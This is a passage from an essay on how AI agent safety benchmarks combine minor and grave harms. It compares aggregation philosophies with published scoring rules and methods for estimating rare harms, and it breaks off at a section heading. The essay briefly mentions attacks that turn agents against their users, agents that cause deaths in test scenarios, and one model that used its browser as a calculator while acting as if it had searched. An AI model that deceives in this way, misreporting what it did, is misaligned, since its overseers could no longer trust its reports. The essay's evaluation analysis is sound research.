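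The differences also measure how reliably the model ranks one harm as worse than another, not how much worse it is. A model that always ranks a two-hour delay as worse than a one-hour delay would place the two delays very far apart.

Neither study varies the number of people who suffer a minor harm while holding a grave harm fixed. Other research on models addresses related questions. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent had to decide whether to stop a chemical leak against instructions, and the harm rose in five steps from a contained breach to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a nearby school. Rewording a scenario changed how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points. *CORDA* (2026) compares lives with lives. All ten models diverted a runaway trolley in more than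 90 percent of runs, killing one person to save five, but most would not kill a healthy patient to save five others. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), models strongly rejected harming some people to help others but endorsed impartial concern for everyone's welfare.

There seems to be no published test of whether a language model thinks that enough minor harms outweigh a grave one. Such a test would be easy to design. An evaluator could ask about one death and a growing number of exposed files, then repeat the question for files and misleading replies, and for a death and misleading replies. The positions predict different answers:

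| Position | Enough files outweigh a death | Enough replies outweigh a file | Enough replies outweigh a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worst-off view | No | No | No |
| Relevance view (cut-off of a tenth) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lexical threshold between files and death | No | Yes | No |
| Lexical threshold between replies and files | Yes | No | No |

The evaluator would have to repeat each question in several wordings and in both orders, and check each set of answers before averaging them.

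### Whether people can grasp large numbers

A person's answer might be mistaken even if it is stable. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll suggest that people may feel little difference between saving 87 lives and saving 88. If each extra victim feels less important than the last, someone may say that no number of headaches outweighs a death because they cannot feel how bad a billion headaches would be. This would be a reason to distrust the answer, since the billionth headache hurts as much as the first.

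The way people perceive numbers could explain the view that no number of minor harms outweighs a grave one only if the total harm people feel approached a limit. Research suggests that perceived quantity instead grows roughly like a logarithm, ever more slowly but without limit. Kindergartners asked to place numbers on a line from 0 to 10 put 3 near the middle. Older children place it correctly, so schooling seems to correct the error, at least for small numbers.

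But a logarithm could explain many refusals without a limit on how bad small harms can feel in total. Suppose the felt badness of *N* equal harms is the severity weight times (1 + log₁₀ *N*), with weights of 1 for a misleading reply, 8 for an exposed file and 24 for a death. Just over 100 exposed files would then feel worse than one death, but it would take more than 10²³ misleading replies, over ten trillion times the world's population. In practice, people would treat that number as "no number". The formula is invented, but it produces the mixed answer that many people give, that some lesser harms can add up to outweigh a death and others cannot. Anyone who followed it would still accept in principle that enough small harms outweigh a death.

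Studies of charitable giving also suggest that people neglect numbers. Donations often hardly increase when the number of victims does, and sometimes they fall. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* points out that these studies compare different numbers of victims with the same affliction, so they provide little evidence about whether mild discomfort can add up to something worse than extreme suffering. This is a fair point, but neglecting numbers would still bias people toward judging the grave harm worse, because the minor harms are always the more numerous ones.

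Voorhoeve's rival explanation is that people apply something like his test of what each person could decently want for themselves. It predicts that the harms people let count against a death will be the ones they think a person may spare themselves rather than save a stranger's life. It also predicts cycles like the one among agents A, B and C. Someone who only has trouble feeling large numbers would still give each record a single total, however distorted, and ranking records by their totals cannot produce a cycle.

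None of the surveys tested for such cycles. Wasson and colleagues cite research that found people's moral judgments transitive, but that research compared kinds of wrongdoing rather than numbers of victims. The British respondents took only about six minutes on average to complete the whole survey, and might have changed their minds after discussing the questions.

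## Which position published agent scores take

Six recent papers on testing AI systems use formulas that imply different positions on aggregation. Most of these formulas do not follow one view throughout, because they treat several harms in the same episode differently from harms in separate episodes.

### The worst violation in each episode

Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's safety in two parts. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule. Harm severity is 1 minus the mean weight of the worst violation in the remaining tasks, where the weight is 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. They then combine the two parts:

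safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (mean weight of the worst violation in those tasks)

The product of the two factors is the weight of each task's worst violation, averaged over all tasks, where a task without violations counts as zero. Only the worst violation within a task matters, but these violations add up across tasks, and four tasks whose worst violation is low-severity count exactly as much as one task whose worst violation is high-severity.

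The table applies this formula to agents A, B and C, with each episode as a task. It has two rows for A. The original A sends one misleading reply in each of 900 episodes, while the other version sends 100 in each of 9 episodes.

| Agent | Episodes with a violation | Mean weight of the worst violation | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 900 replies in 900 episodes | 90% | 0.25 | 0.775 |
| A, 900 replies in 9 episodes | 0.9% | 0.25 | 0.998 |
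| B | 4.1% | 0.268 | 0.989 |
| C | 1.2% | 0.5 | 0.994 |

Agent A scores worst of the three when its replies span 900 episodes and best when they span 9. It ties with B at 44 episodes and with C at 24, although the number of misleading replies stays the same.

None of the four positions justifies this. If each episode serves one user, each user in the packed version receives 100 misleading replies and loses about five hours. All four positions add up one person's losses, but the safety score counts only one of the harms to each user, while adding up harms to users in different episodes. If an episode involves many people, as when an agent works through a queue of messages, the score applies the worst-off view to people in the same episode and the additive view to people in different ones.

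Reading harm severity on its own creates another problem. B's harm severity is 0.73 because its 40 minor violations dilute the death in the average. If B had caused the death but misled nobody, its harm severity would be 0, the worst possible score. Misleading 40 people therefore improves B's harm severity score. The combined score corrects for this, because the extra violations also lower compliance.

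Rabanser and colleagues also calculate an overall reliability score by averaging an agent's scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave out safety because they regard safety violations as rare, extreme events. An agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent would lose very little if safety were averaged with the other qualities. They prefer to treat safety as a hard constraint, so that no gain in the other qualities can make up for a decline in it. This is a form of lexical priority, although it ranks safety above an agent's other qualities rather than grave harms above minor ones.

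Rabanser and colleagues' reasoning is sound, but it also counts against their own safety score, which is an average over tasks. The agent in their example causes catastrophes and has a safety score of 0.99. An agent that commits one low-severity violation in 5 percent of its tasks, and no other violations, ranks below it with a score of 0.9875. They also report violations by severity, which lets readers avoid this mistake. In their tests of customer-service agents, high-severity violations were rare and incorrect charges and refunds were the most common problem, so low- and medium-severity violations probably account for most of the differences in the combined score.

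### Grading an episode by its peak

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) also grades each episode by the worst thing the agent did, from level 0 (no harm) to level 6, but reports how many episodes reached each level instead of averaging the levels. Tests like this, in which someone tries to make an agent act against its user, usually report the share of attacks that succeed. That share is a count score, because every success counts as one regardless of what the agent went on to do.

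The two ways of scoring gave conflicting results about a defense for GPT-4o mini, one of the four models in the study. With the defense, the share of successful attacks fell from 48 to 40 percent, but the number of episodes at the two gravest levels rose from one to three. The design gives about 50 episodes each with and without the defense, so the counts by level are roughly as follows.

| Measure | Without the defense | With the defense | Better result |
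|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that succeeded | 48% | 40% | With |
| Episodes at level 4 or above | 31 | 27 | With |
| Episodes at level 5 or above | 1 | 3 | Without |
| Worst single episode | Level 6 | Level 6 | Tie |

These numbers are too small to show that the defense made grave harm more likely. Four such episodes assigned at random to two groups of 50 would split at least as unevenly as three to one about 62 percent of the time. The fall in successful attacks could easily be chance too. But the example shows that the same runs can make a defense look helpful, harmful or useless, depending on the scoring rule.

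A weighted sum could support either side, depending on the weights. With the defense, there were six fewer episodes at level 4, one more at level 5 and one more at level 6. Ignoring the lower levels, the defense made things worse only if the two additional grave episodes together outweigh six at level 4. The scale can't be used to determine this because it ranks the levels without measuring how much worse each one is. Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the attacks the defense failed to stop became more dangerous. That is a reasonable description of the counts, but a risky conclusion to draw from so few episodes.

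A second defense cut the attack success rate from 40 percent to zero, but one episode still reached level 4, meaning that it harmed someone other than the user. The benchmark missed this harm because it checked for one particular outcome and the agent did harm in another way. The count was therefore wrong before any question of how to weight harms arose.

The scale departs from worst-case scoring at level 6, which is for episodes in which an agent completes two or more harmful actions of rising severity. Under Owiredu-Ashley's definition, an action at level 3 followed by one at level 4 puts the episode at level 6, above an episode with a single action at level 5. Lesser harms can together outrank a graver one only in this case. An action at level 4 followed by one at level 3 does not qualify, because severity must rise.

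This exception was also the hardest part of the scale for language models to apply. Owiredu-Ashley asked three models to grade the episodes. Their grades generally agreed closely with the programmed grading, but all three put every level-6 episode at level 4 because they graded the worst single action and missed the chain. With these models as judges, the number of episodes at the two gravest levels would have fallen from one to zero without the defense and from three to one with it.

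### A line between carelessness and misconduct

Li and colleagues report both the mean severity of runs, on a scale from 0 to 5, and a threshold rate, the share of runs with a severity of 3 or more, so the two approaches can be compared directly. The mean fits the additive view. The threshold rate resembles a lexical threshold, except that it ignores runs below 3 even when models tie. It also counts a run with a severity of 3 as much as one with a severity of 5. Two pairs of models tied on the threshold rate, at 28.8 and 43.8 percent. In each pair one model had a higher mean, although the difference in the second pair could be due to chance. Someone who believed in a lexical threshold would want to use the lesser violations to break such ties.

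The two scores put 10 of the 66 pairs among the twelve models in opposite orders. Eight of the ten involve Llama-4-Maverick, which came second on the threshold rate and tenth on the mean. The largest discrepancy is with Qwen3.6-27B, which had a threshold rate of 43.8 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for Llama-4-Maverick, but an almost identical mean, at 1.67 compared with 1.68. The other two pairs involve gpt-oss-20b, which had a lower threshold rate than Kimi-K2.6 and Minimax-M2.7 but a higher mean.

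Runs below the line contribute at least half of Llama-4-Maverick's mean, so its 62 runs there have an average severity of more than 1. On this scale, a 1 means that the agent considered something unethical and decided against it, and a 2 means that it was negligent. Many of the 62 runs must therefore have scored 1 or 2. Whether that should count against the model depends on how scores should be aggregated and on what the line stands for.

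The threshold separates intentional misconduct from everything else. Dorsey would instead base it on what happens to the victim, placing it where a harm destroys the projects that shape a person's life. An agent that carelessly corrupts a patient's records can do as much damage as one that falsifies them to meet a target, but only the second crosses the threshold. The threshold rate is therefore better evidence of whether an agent can be trusted to obey rules under pressure than of how much harm it does.

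Li and colleagues make the threshold rate their main score because it answers a yes-or-no question that matters to someone deciding whether to use an agent. It also depends less on how each judge uses the scale. Four language models scored the runs, and at least three of them agreed on which side of the threshold a run fell in 96.5 percent of cases. This is a good practical reason to prefer the rate, but it does not show that lesser misconduct has no weight.

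They also compared models with their predecessors. The table shows four of the nine families:

| Family | Threshold rate, old to new | Mean severity, old to new | Which change is larger than chance would explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5.1 to 5.5) | 6.3% to 21.2% | 0.39 to 0.71 | Threshold rate only |
| GLM (4.6 to 5.1) | 30.4% to 25.0% | 1.96 to 0.92 | Mean severity only |
| Kimi K2 (0905 to 2.6) | 32.5% to 33.8% | 1.47 to 1.34 | Neither |
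| Smaller Qwen (3-30B to 3.6-27B) | 39.2% to 43.8% | 1.76 to 1.67 | Neither |

Judged by the mean alone, GLM became much safer and GPT may not have changed, but judged by the threshold rate alone, GPT became worse and GLM may not have changed. The two scores moved in opposite directions for Kimi K2 and the smaller Qwen model, though by amounts that could be noise.

The comparison between Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-5.5 has the same feature. Llama-4-Maverick has a slightly better threshold rate, but the gap is small enough that a different set of 40 scenarios could easily have reversed it. GPT-5.5 has the better mean, by far more than the uncertainty in either model's mean. Anyone who reads only the threshold rates could conclude that Llama-4-Maverick behaves slightly better and miss the clearer difference in favor of GPT-5.5.

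### The worst five percent

A tail average is the mean severity over a fixed share of the worst episodes. To calculate it for the worst 5 percent of 1,000 episodes, an evaluator sorts the episodes by severity, takes the top 50 and averages them. With severity weights of 1, 8 and 24, the results for the three agents are:

- A: 50 × 1 / 50 = 1.00
- B: (24 + 40 × 1) / 50 = 1.28
- C: 12 × 8 / 50 = 1.92

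The nine other episodes in B's tail and the 38 others in C's are clean and count as zero. A ranks best and C worst. Over the worst 10 percent, the totals for B and C do not change, but the evaluator divides them by 100, while A still has a misleading reply in every episode in its tail. The averages are 1.00 for A, 0.64 for B and 0.96 for C, so A goes from best to worst.

| Share of episodes in the tail | A | B | C | Order, best first |
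|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (1 episode) | 1.00 | 24.00 | 8.00 | A, C, B |
| 1% (10 episodes) | 1.00 | 3.30 | 8.00 | A, B, C |
| 5% (50 episodes) | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.92 | A, B, C |
| 7% (70 episodes) | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.37 | B, A, C |
| 10% (100 episodes) | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.96 | B, C, A |
| 100% (all episodes) | 0.90 | 0.064 | 0.096 | B, C, A |

The tail average equals the worst-case score when the tail contains one episode and the mean when it contains every episode. Evaluators can set the score anywhere between the two by choosing the share of episodes in the tail. In this example, that choice determines whether the agent that caused a death ranks last, second or first.

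Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, measure social harm mainly by a tail average, the mean score over the worst 5 percent of prompts, which they call conditional value at risk. They gave eleven language models the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects, so each score concerns a single reply and not an agent's actions over an episode. Three models, two of which were also among the eleven, judged each reply for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. Each kind of harm, at a level *h* between 0 and 1, adds −log(1 − *h*) to the reply's score, apart from a tiny correction that keeps the logarithm finite.

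The score adds up the four kinds of harm in each reply, so several moderate harms can outweigh one that is nearly as bad as possible. A reply with a level of 0.5 for every kind of harm gets a score of 2.77, while a reply with 0.9 for one kind and 0 for the rest gets 2.30. Outweighing a single harm becomes harder as its level approaches 1, because the logarithm makes its contribution rise steeply.

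Harms in the worst 5 percent of replies also add up, but minor harms alone can never raise an agent's tail average above 1.00. Suppose a second agent causes one death in 1,000 episodes and does nothing else wrong. Its tail average at 5 percent is the weight of a death divided by 50. At a weight of 24, that is 0.48, so the agent ranks better than A. At a weight above 50, the agent ranks worse than any agent whose violations are all minor, however many there are.

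The tail average thus puts a ceiling on minor harms, much like the ceilings that Steuwer considered, and it shares their drawback of putting a ceiling on grave harms too. An agent that causes a death in 5 percent of its episodes has the same tail average, 24, as an agent that causes a death in every episode. This is unlikely to matter for ordinary agents, but it could matter in a test designed to provoke grave violations.

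The definition of the cut-off can also change the ranking when many scores tie. Abhishek and colleagues define it as the lowest score that at least 95 percent of prompts do not exceed, and they average every prompt at or above it. Ties should make little difference to their own results, because scores that combine several judges and several kinds of harm rarely tie. In a log of agent violations, however, most episodes tie at zero. B has 959 clean episodes out of 1,000, so its cut-off is 0 and its score is the mean of all episodes, 0.064. C would score 0.096 and A would still score 1.00. An evaluator who copied the formula would therefore rank B first, whereas averaging exactly the 50 worst episodes ranks it second.

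The argument for using the tail average is clearer than how much difference it made for the eleven models. The mean and the tail average put the models in a different order in only one of the 55 pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher tail average (3.78 against 3.50). Abhishek and colleagues say that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their exposure to extreme harm and in how much their scores vary. But in their main results table, no two models with similar means have tail averages that differ by close to a factor of two. The worst model's mean is about 14 times the best model's, while its tail average is only about five times as high.

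The order of the models also barely changed when the tail covered the worst 10 or 2.5 percent of prompts. This is probably because the models differ mostly in how harmful their replies are in general, so the ones with the worst extremes also have the worst averages. Agents A, B and C do different kinds of harm, and the ranking of such agents depends most on the scoring rule.

Abhishek and colleagues recommend using the tail average mainly to exclude models. An evaluator sets a limit, rejects every model whose tail average exceeds it regardless of the model's mean, and puts models that the data cannot separate in the same tier. With a limit of 1.5 over the worst 5 percent, the evaluator would reject C and keep A and B. This rule gives extreme harm the same kind of priority that Rabanser and colleagues give to safety, since good performance elsewhere cannot make up for exceeding the limit.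 The evaluator can still compare the remaining agents on some other basis.

### Choosing weights that keep the ranking stable

NOHARM, the medical benchmark that supplied the weights 1, 8 and 24, is openly additive. Wu and colleagues had physicians rate the possible actions for each patient, including what harm would follow from leaving out an appropriate action or recommending an inappropriate one. They then calculated two weighted shares for each model's advice:

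- precision = weight of the recommended actions that experts considered appropriate / weight of all recommended actions that were in the experts' list
- recall = weight of the appropriate actions that the model recommended / weight of all appropriate actions

The score for a case is its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Actions that the experts found equivocal have a weight of one third, and a partly correct recommendation gets half credit. Suppose a patient needs three actions, whose omission could cause severe, moderate and mild harm, with weights of 24, 8 and 1. A model that leaves out only the first has a recall of 9/33, or 27 percent. A model that leaves out the other two has a recall of 24/33, or 73 percent. Three moderate omissions lower recall as much as one severe omission.

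Each case concerns one patient, so adding points within a case is uncontroversial. Wu and colleagues apply the additive view when they average the cases, counting every patient equally. A model that fails one patient completely and treats another perfectly gets the same mean as a model that scores 0.5 for both. Because no case can score below 0, a catastrophic error for one patient can't lower a model's average by more than that patient's share.

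Wu and colleagues chose their weights to keep the ranking of models stable. They tried many combinations and checked how much the ranking changed between neighboring combinations on their grid. They then picked the lowest weights at which the rankings had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.95, which means that about one pair of models in 40 switched order.

This is useful because readers who would have chosen slightly different weights can still rely on most of the ranking. But stability does not show that the weights are right. In the example of the three agents, the weighted sum ranks B first and A last with weights of 1, 8 and 24. The order does not change if the evaluator moves the moderate weight between 7 and 9 and the grave weight between 20 and 28, so B, the agent that caused a death, stays in first place. To discover this problem, an evaluator would have to try weights much further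 away, such as a grave weight of 57 or more.

The weights also treat harmful advice and failure to recommend something the patient needs as equally bad. Omissions accounted for more than 80 percent of the severe errors. Many people think doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and they would want separate weights for the two kinds of error. A weighted sum could easily include these, but the evaluator would have to say how much worse harmful advice is.

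Wu and colleagues also report a threshold rate, the share of cases with a potentially severe error. It ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 percent across models, compared with 37 percent for doing nothing. This score uses no weights, so it is an alternative for readers who reject treating 24 mild errors as equal to one severe error. Like other threshold scores, it does not count errors below the threshold. The threshold is also strict, since an error qualified as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed that it was.

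### A ceiling on the total

The formula in Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, scores what an agent could do before anyone has seen it do anything. The score is for banks and similar institutions that need to decide how closely to supervise each agent. It combines the harm that a wrong output could do (*I*, from 1 to 10), the agent's freedom from human oversight (*A*, from 1 to 5) and the tools it can use. Each tool has a weight, from 0.5 for one that only reads internal data to 5 for one that takes an irreversible action, such as sending money. With *T* as the tool total, the score is:

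*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × min(*T*, 20)

Narayanan and Nagaraj capped the tool total at 20 because many low-risk tools could otherwise add up to a high score, the same problem that divides the additive view from its rivals. One agent in their simulated inventory can only read logs and documents, but it has 60 tools with a total weight of 30. Its impact is 2 and its autonomy is 1, so multiplying them and adding the uncapped tool total gives a score of 32, which they consider far too high for an agent that can do so little damage. With the cap and the 0.6 and 0.4 weights, its score is 9.2, and it stays in the lowest of three supervision tiers.

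The tools alone can contribute at most 8 points, and the middle tier starts at 15.2, so no number of tools can lift a harmless agent out of the lowest tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj claim somewhat more than this when they call the score immune to inflation by the number of tools. Trivial tools can still move some agents into a higher tier. An agent with an impact of 7 and complete autonomy has 21 points before its tools count, and 40 read-only tools are enough to raise it to 29, above the top tier's threshold of 28.5.

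The cap also applies to dangerous tools. Four tools for irreversible actions reach the cap of 20, so an agent with ten of them gets the same tool total as an agent with four, or as the agent with 60 read-only tools. The other half of the formula may still separate these agents, since whoever assigns the impact score should notice that one of them can send money.

An evaluator who applied the idea to violations would have to decide what to cap. If each agent's total were capped at 50, the weighted sums of 900, 64 and 96 would all become 50, and A, B and C would tie. A cap of 20 on minor violations only would leave 20 for A, 44 for B and 96 for C. No number of misleading replies could then outweigh a death, weighted at 24, while exposed files still could. Most people give the same answer about headaches and lost legs, but under this cap misleading replies after the twentieth add nothing to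 the agent's total.

### Rules, positions and what they leave out

None of these scores fits the relevance view, because on that view, whether a harm counts depends on which other agent is in the comparison. The table lists the closest position for each score, and several rules combine two positions.

| Rule | Used by | Position it implies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst violation in each task, averaged over tasks | Rabanser and colleagues | Worst-off view within a task, additive view across tasks | Every violation in a task except the worst |
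| Peak level of each episode, with a count for each level | Owiredu-Ashley | Worst-off view within an episode, except for chains of rising severity; none across episodes | Lesser actions that are not part of such a chain |
| Threshold rate | Li and colleagues; Wu and colleagues | Lexical threshold without its lower tier | Everything below the line and all differences above it |
| Mean severity | Li and colleagues | Additive view | Whether the total comes from a few grave runs or many minor ones |
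| Tail average over the worst 5% | Abhishek and colleagues | Additive view within the tail, with a ceiling on each level of harm | The other 95%, including grave harms that do not fit in the tail |
| Severity-weighted F1 score, averaged over cases | Wu and colleagues | Additive view | The difference between doing harm and failing to prevent it |
| Capped weighted sum | Narayanan and Nagaraj | Additive view up to a ceiling | Everything above the cap, whether trivial or dangerous |

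## How the purpose of a score changes the answer

The philosophers' cases nearly all concern a rescuer deciding whom to help. Hart, for example, describes partially aggregative views as being about competing claims to aid. An evaluator instead scores harm that an agent caused. The evaluator may want to measure that harm, predict what the agent will do next, or keep a dangerous agent out of use. The case for adding up small harms is stronger for some of these purposes than for others.

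### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

A rescuer who saves a life instead of curing headaches did not cause the headaches, but agent B caused a death. Moral restrictions on killing and deceiving may therefore apply to the agent however the harms add up.

Suppose an agent that runs a pharmacy chain knows that one packet in a shipment of painkillers is poisoned. If it sends the shipment out, five million people get relief from a headache and one person dies. Every rule for combining violations ranks the agent higher if it holds the shipment back, even though someone who takes the additive view may think that sending it gives the better outcome. This is because a violation is a harmful or wrong action, and failing to relieve the headaches doesn't count as one. Even the weighted sum is 24 for sending the shipment and 0 for holding it back. A score made only from violations therefore gives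 priority to not causing harm, whichever rule combines them.

One drawback is that an agent that refuses every task gets a perfect score. The medical benchmark by Wu and colleagues avoids this by also counting omissions as errors.

The restrictions are less useful for choosing between A and B, because both agents caused the harm in their records. The restrictions cover deceiving people as well as killing them, and A deceived people 900 times. Most people think the restriction on killing is much stricter, but that doesn't settle whether one killing is worse than 900 minor deceptions, which is the original question about aggregation.

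The company choosing an agent can decide to use none of the three, whereas in the rescue cases somebody suffers whatever the rescuer does. A ranking doesn't show whether the best of the three is good enough to use.

### Ranking outcomes and deciding what to do

Horton distinguishes partially aggregative views about which outcomes are worse from views that concern only what people ought to do. Norcross (2009), in *Two dogmas of deontology*, similarly separates two objections to consequentialism, one to adding up the value of what happens to different people and the other to letting such totals decide what is permissible.

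Liao and Lim (2024) argue in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* that a rescuer should save a young woman from death rather than spare any number of people from liver spots. Their view is about what people ought to do, and they take no position on whether her death would be a worse outcome than billions of people having liver spots. They draw a fixed line between claims, which they illustrate with Liao's theory of what people need for basic activities such as friendship, learning and play. Death, lost fingers and a very bad case of the flu fall above the line, and liver spots and hangovers fall below it. When all competing claims fall below the line, the rescuer may help either group.

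This gives the rescuer some freedom, but it would make a poor measure of harm. If misleading replies fall below the line, a company would be permitted to choose either an agent that misled ten users or one that misled a million others. An evaluator would still want the score to show that the second agent did more harm.

Someone who always sides with Ann can therefore use a weighted sum to measure harm without contradicting themselves. But when a company uses the same ranking to choose between agents, the agent that does less harm in total may not be the one it ought to choose.

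### Many small harms to one person

Many agents work for the same user every day. If all of A's misleading replies went to one user, the 45 lost hours would add up under all four positions.

A series of small changes can be confusing even when they all affect one person. Norcross discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn about a man attached to a device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has settings from 0 to 1,000, and each step up is too small for him to feel. He gets $10,000 for every step, so he always takes the next one. At 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would return all the money to go back to 0.

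Quinn concludes that the man's preferences are not transitive. Norcross replies that some of the steps must make the man less comfortable, even if he cannot tell which. The man does not scream at setting 0 and screams a lot at setting 1,000, so his behavior must change somewhere in between. An evaluator who grades each misleading reply separately can overlook harm in much the same way, giving every reply the lowest harm grade without noticing that one user has lost more than a working week.

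Harms to one person can also help set the severity weights. Suppose the user who lost 45 hours considers that loss about as bad as having a medical file exposed. One exposed file then counts as much as 900 misleading replies instead of 8. If a death still counts as much as three exposed files, the weights are 1, 900 and 2,700, and the weighted sums are 900 for A, 2,740 for B and 10,800 for C. A now ranks first and C last.

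The user might answer differently if the 45 hours were lost all at once, so the figure of 900 is rough. But the question is only about the user's own life, so even people who reject adding up harms to different people can answer it. To use such answers, an evaluator needs logs that identify who suffered each harm. The evaluator can then grade each person's total loss before deciding how to compare different people's losses.

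### Measuring harm that has already happened

The additive view is most plausible when a company wants to know how much harm an agent did last year, perhaps to decide whether its supervision was worth the cost. Adding up past harm doesn't require anyone to let Ann die to relieve other people's headaches, and the company can still say that some of the agent's actions were wrong whatever the total.

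A weighted sum also gives consistent results when the company combines records. The harm totals for January and February add up to the total for both months, so an agent with a lower total than another in each month also has a lower total over the two.

Taurek would still object that nobody suffers the total. That is a reason to interpret the total carefully, but a company comparing two years needs to record that 900 users lost time in one and only 9 in the other. A more serious problem is that poorly chosen weights make the total misleading.

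### Predicting what an agent will do

For someone deciding whether to use an agent next year, last year's harm matters mainly as evidence of how the agent will behave. A minor violation can then matter more than its severity weight suggests. Agent A misled users in 90 percent of its 1,000 episodes, with a margin of error of only about two percentage points. The same habit could do much more damage in another job, such as answering questions about medicines.

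A pattern in an agent's mistakes can also help a developer find their cause. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that language models' rare mistakes on math word problems came mostly from a few inputs. In one type of problem, 82 percent of gpt-oss-20b's mistakes occurred when the question contained the fraction 2/7. If B's 40 misleading replies all followed one kind of request, a developer might be able to prevent them with a single fix. The developer would need separate evidence to determine whether an agent that misleads people about small things is also more likely to cause a death, because severity weights don't measure that.

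Grave violations are much harder to predict because they are rare. If an agent causes a death in a share *p* of its episodes, and the episodes are independent, the chance of no deaths in 1,000 episodes is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.3 percent, so A's record of zero deaths is compatible with a true rate of up to about one death in 334 episodes.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* episodes without a failure. At 95 percent confidence, it is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with computer networks, applies this formula to damage and estimates that it takes a few hundred runs per setting to support a claim that damage occurs less than 1 percent of the time.

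B's one death is compatible with a death rate anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.56 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval), and by the same standard A's rate could be as high as 0.37 percent. These ranges overlap so much that an evaluator cannot tell which agent is more likely to cause a death. If both had the same rate and caused one death between them, A would have been as likely to cause it as B. The worst-case and tiered scores still rank B last, which fairly describes what happened in the test but is weak evidence about how the agents will behave in the future.

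*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures how much a test result should change the odds between two hypotheses, such as that an agent does harm at a certain rate or at half that rate. The table applies this method to a test of 1,000 episodes. A number below 1 means the result makes the higher rate less likely.

| Rates compared | Effect of no deaths on the odds of the higher rate | Effect of one death |
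|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 | × 0.006 | × 0.013 |
| 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 | × 0.61 | × 1.21 |
| 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 200,000 | × 0.995 | × 1.99 |

In the first comparison, even one death is reassuring, because an agent that causes one death per 100 episodes would probably have caused about ten. In the last comparison, a clean record barely changes the odds of the higher rate, while one death nearly doubles them. Kaur adds that testers can show a model is capable of a harm by reproducing it, but cannot use a clean record to show that it is incapable.

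Tests that try to provoke harm can provide more evidence per run than ordinary prompts. For example, a test might provoke harm in 90 percent of runs with an unsafe model and 10 percent with a safe one, while ordinary prompts lead to harm in 0.1 percent of the unsafe model's replies and 0.05 percent of the safe one's. One harmless run of the test is then as informative as about 4,400 harmless replies to ordinary prompts. A test that provokes harm equally often in both models gives no evidence about which is safer. Harm in these tests does not show how much harm users would suffer, so an evaluator should not add it to the harm from ordinary use.

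### Estimating rare harms with fewer tests

The number of episodes needed to measure a rare harm soon becomes impractical. Showing at 95 percent confidence that the death rate is below 1 in 10,000 episodes takes about 30,000 episodes without a death. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million runs.

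Testing failure-prone inputs more often, then correcting for the extra tests, reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. It also revealed differences that ordinary tests would miss, such as failure rates of 0.025 and 0.061 percent for two models on one type of problem.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original model would give those answers 5,000 times less often. Counting each harmful answer as 1/5,000 gives an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000 for the original model. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of that size from 500 samples.

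They also showed that a single answer can be misleading. When they took one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0 percent of the requests to Llama and 63.9 percent of those to Qwen. The method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single replies, with a language model judging which were harmful.

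*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model gives extreme replies, using only the replies themselves. The method keeps the prompts that produce the most extreme replies, generates variations of them and repeats the process. If it keeps a tenth of the prompts in each of three rounds, the last group represents 1 in 1,000 of the original distribution. With as few as 200 evaluations, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models wrote extremely long replies or repeated themselves. They generated the prompts artificially and warn that the rates are not estimates of what happens in actual use.

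Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested a method closer to actual use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and compared the rate of misbehavior in those replies with the new model's rate after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The worst, off by a factor of 21, was for how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

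Overall, the method did no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, though it did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least half. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

None of these studies estimates how often an agent causes deaths, so an evaluator who gives a death a very large weight may be multiplying that weight by an unknown rate. If the weight is one million, B's expected harm per episode is between 25 and 5,600, and A's is between 0.9 and 3,700. A's 900 misleading replies contribute only 0.9 to its figure.

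### Training penalties and release gates

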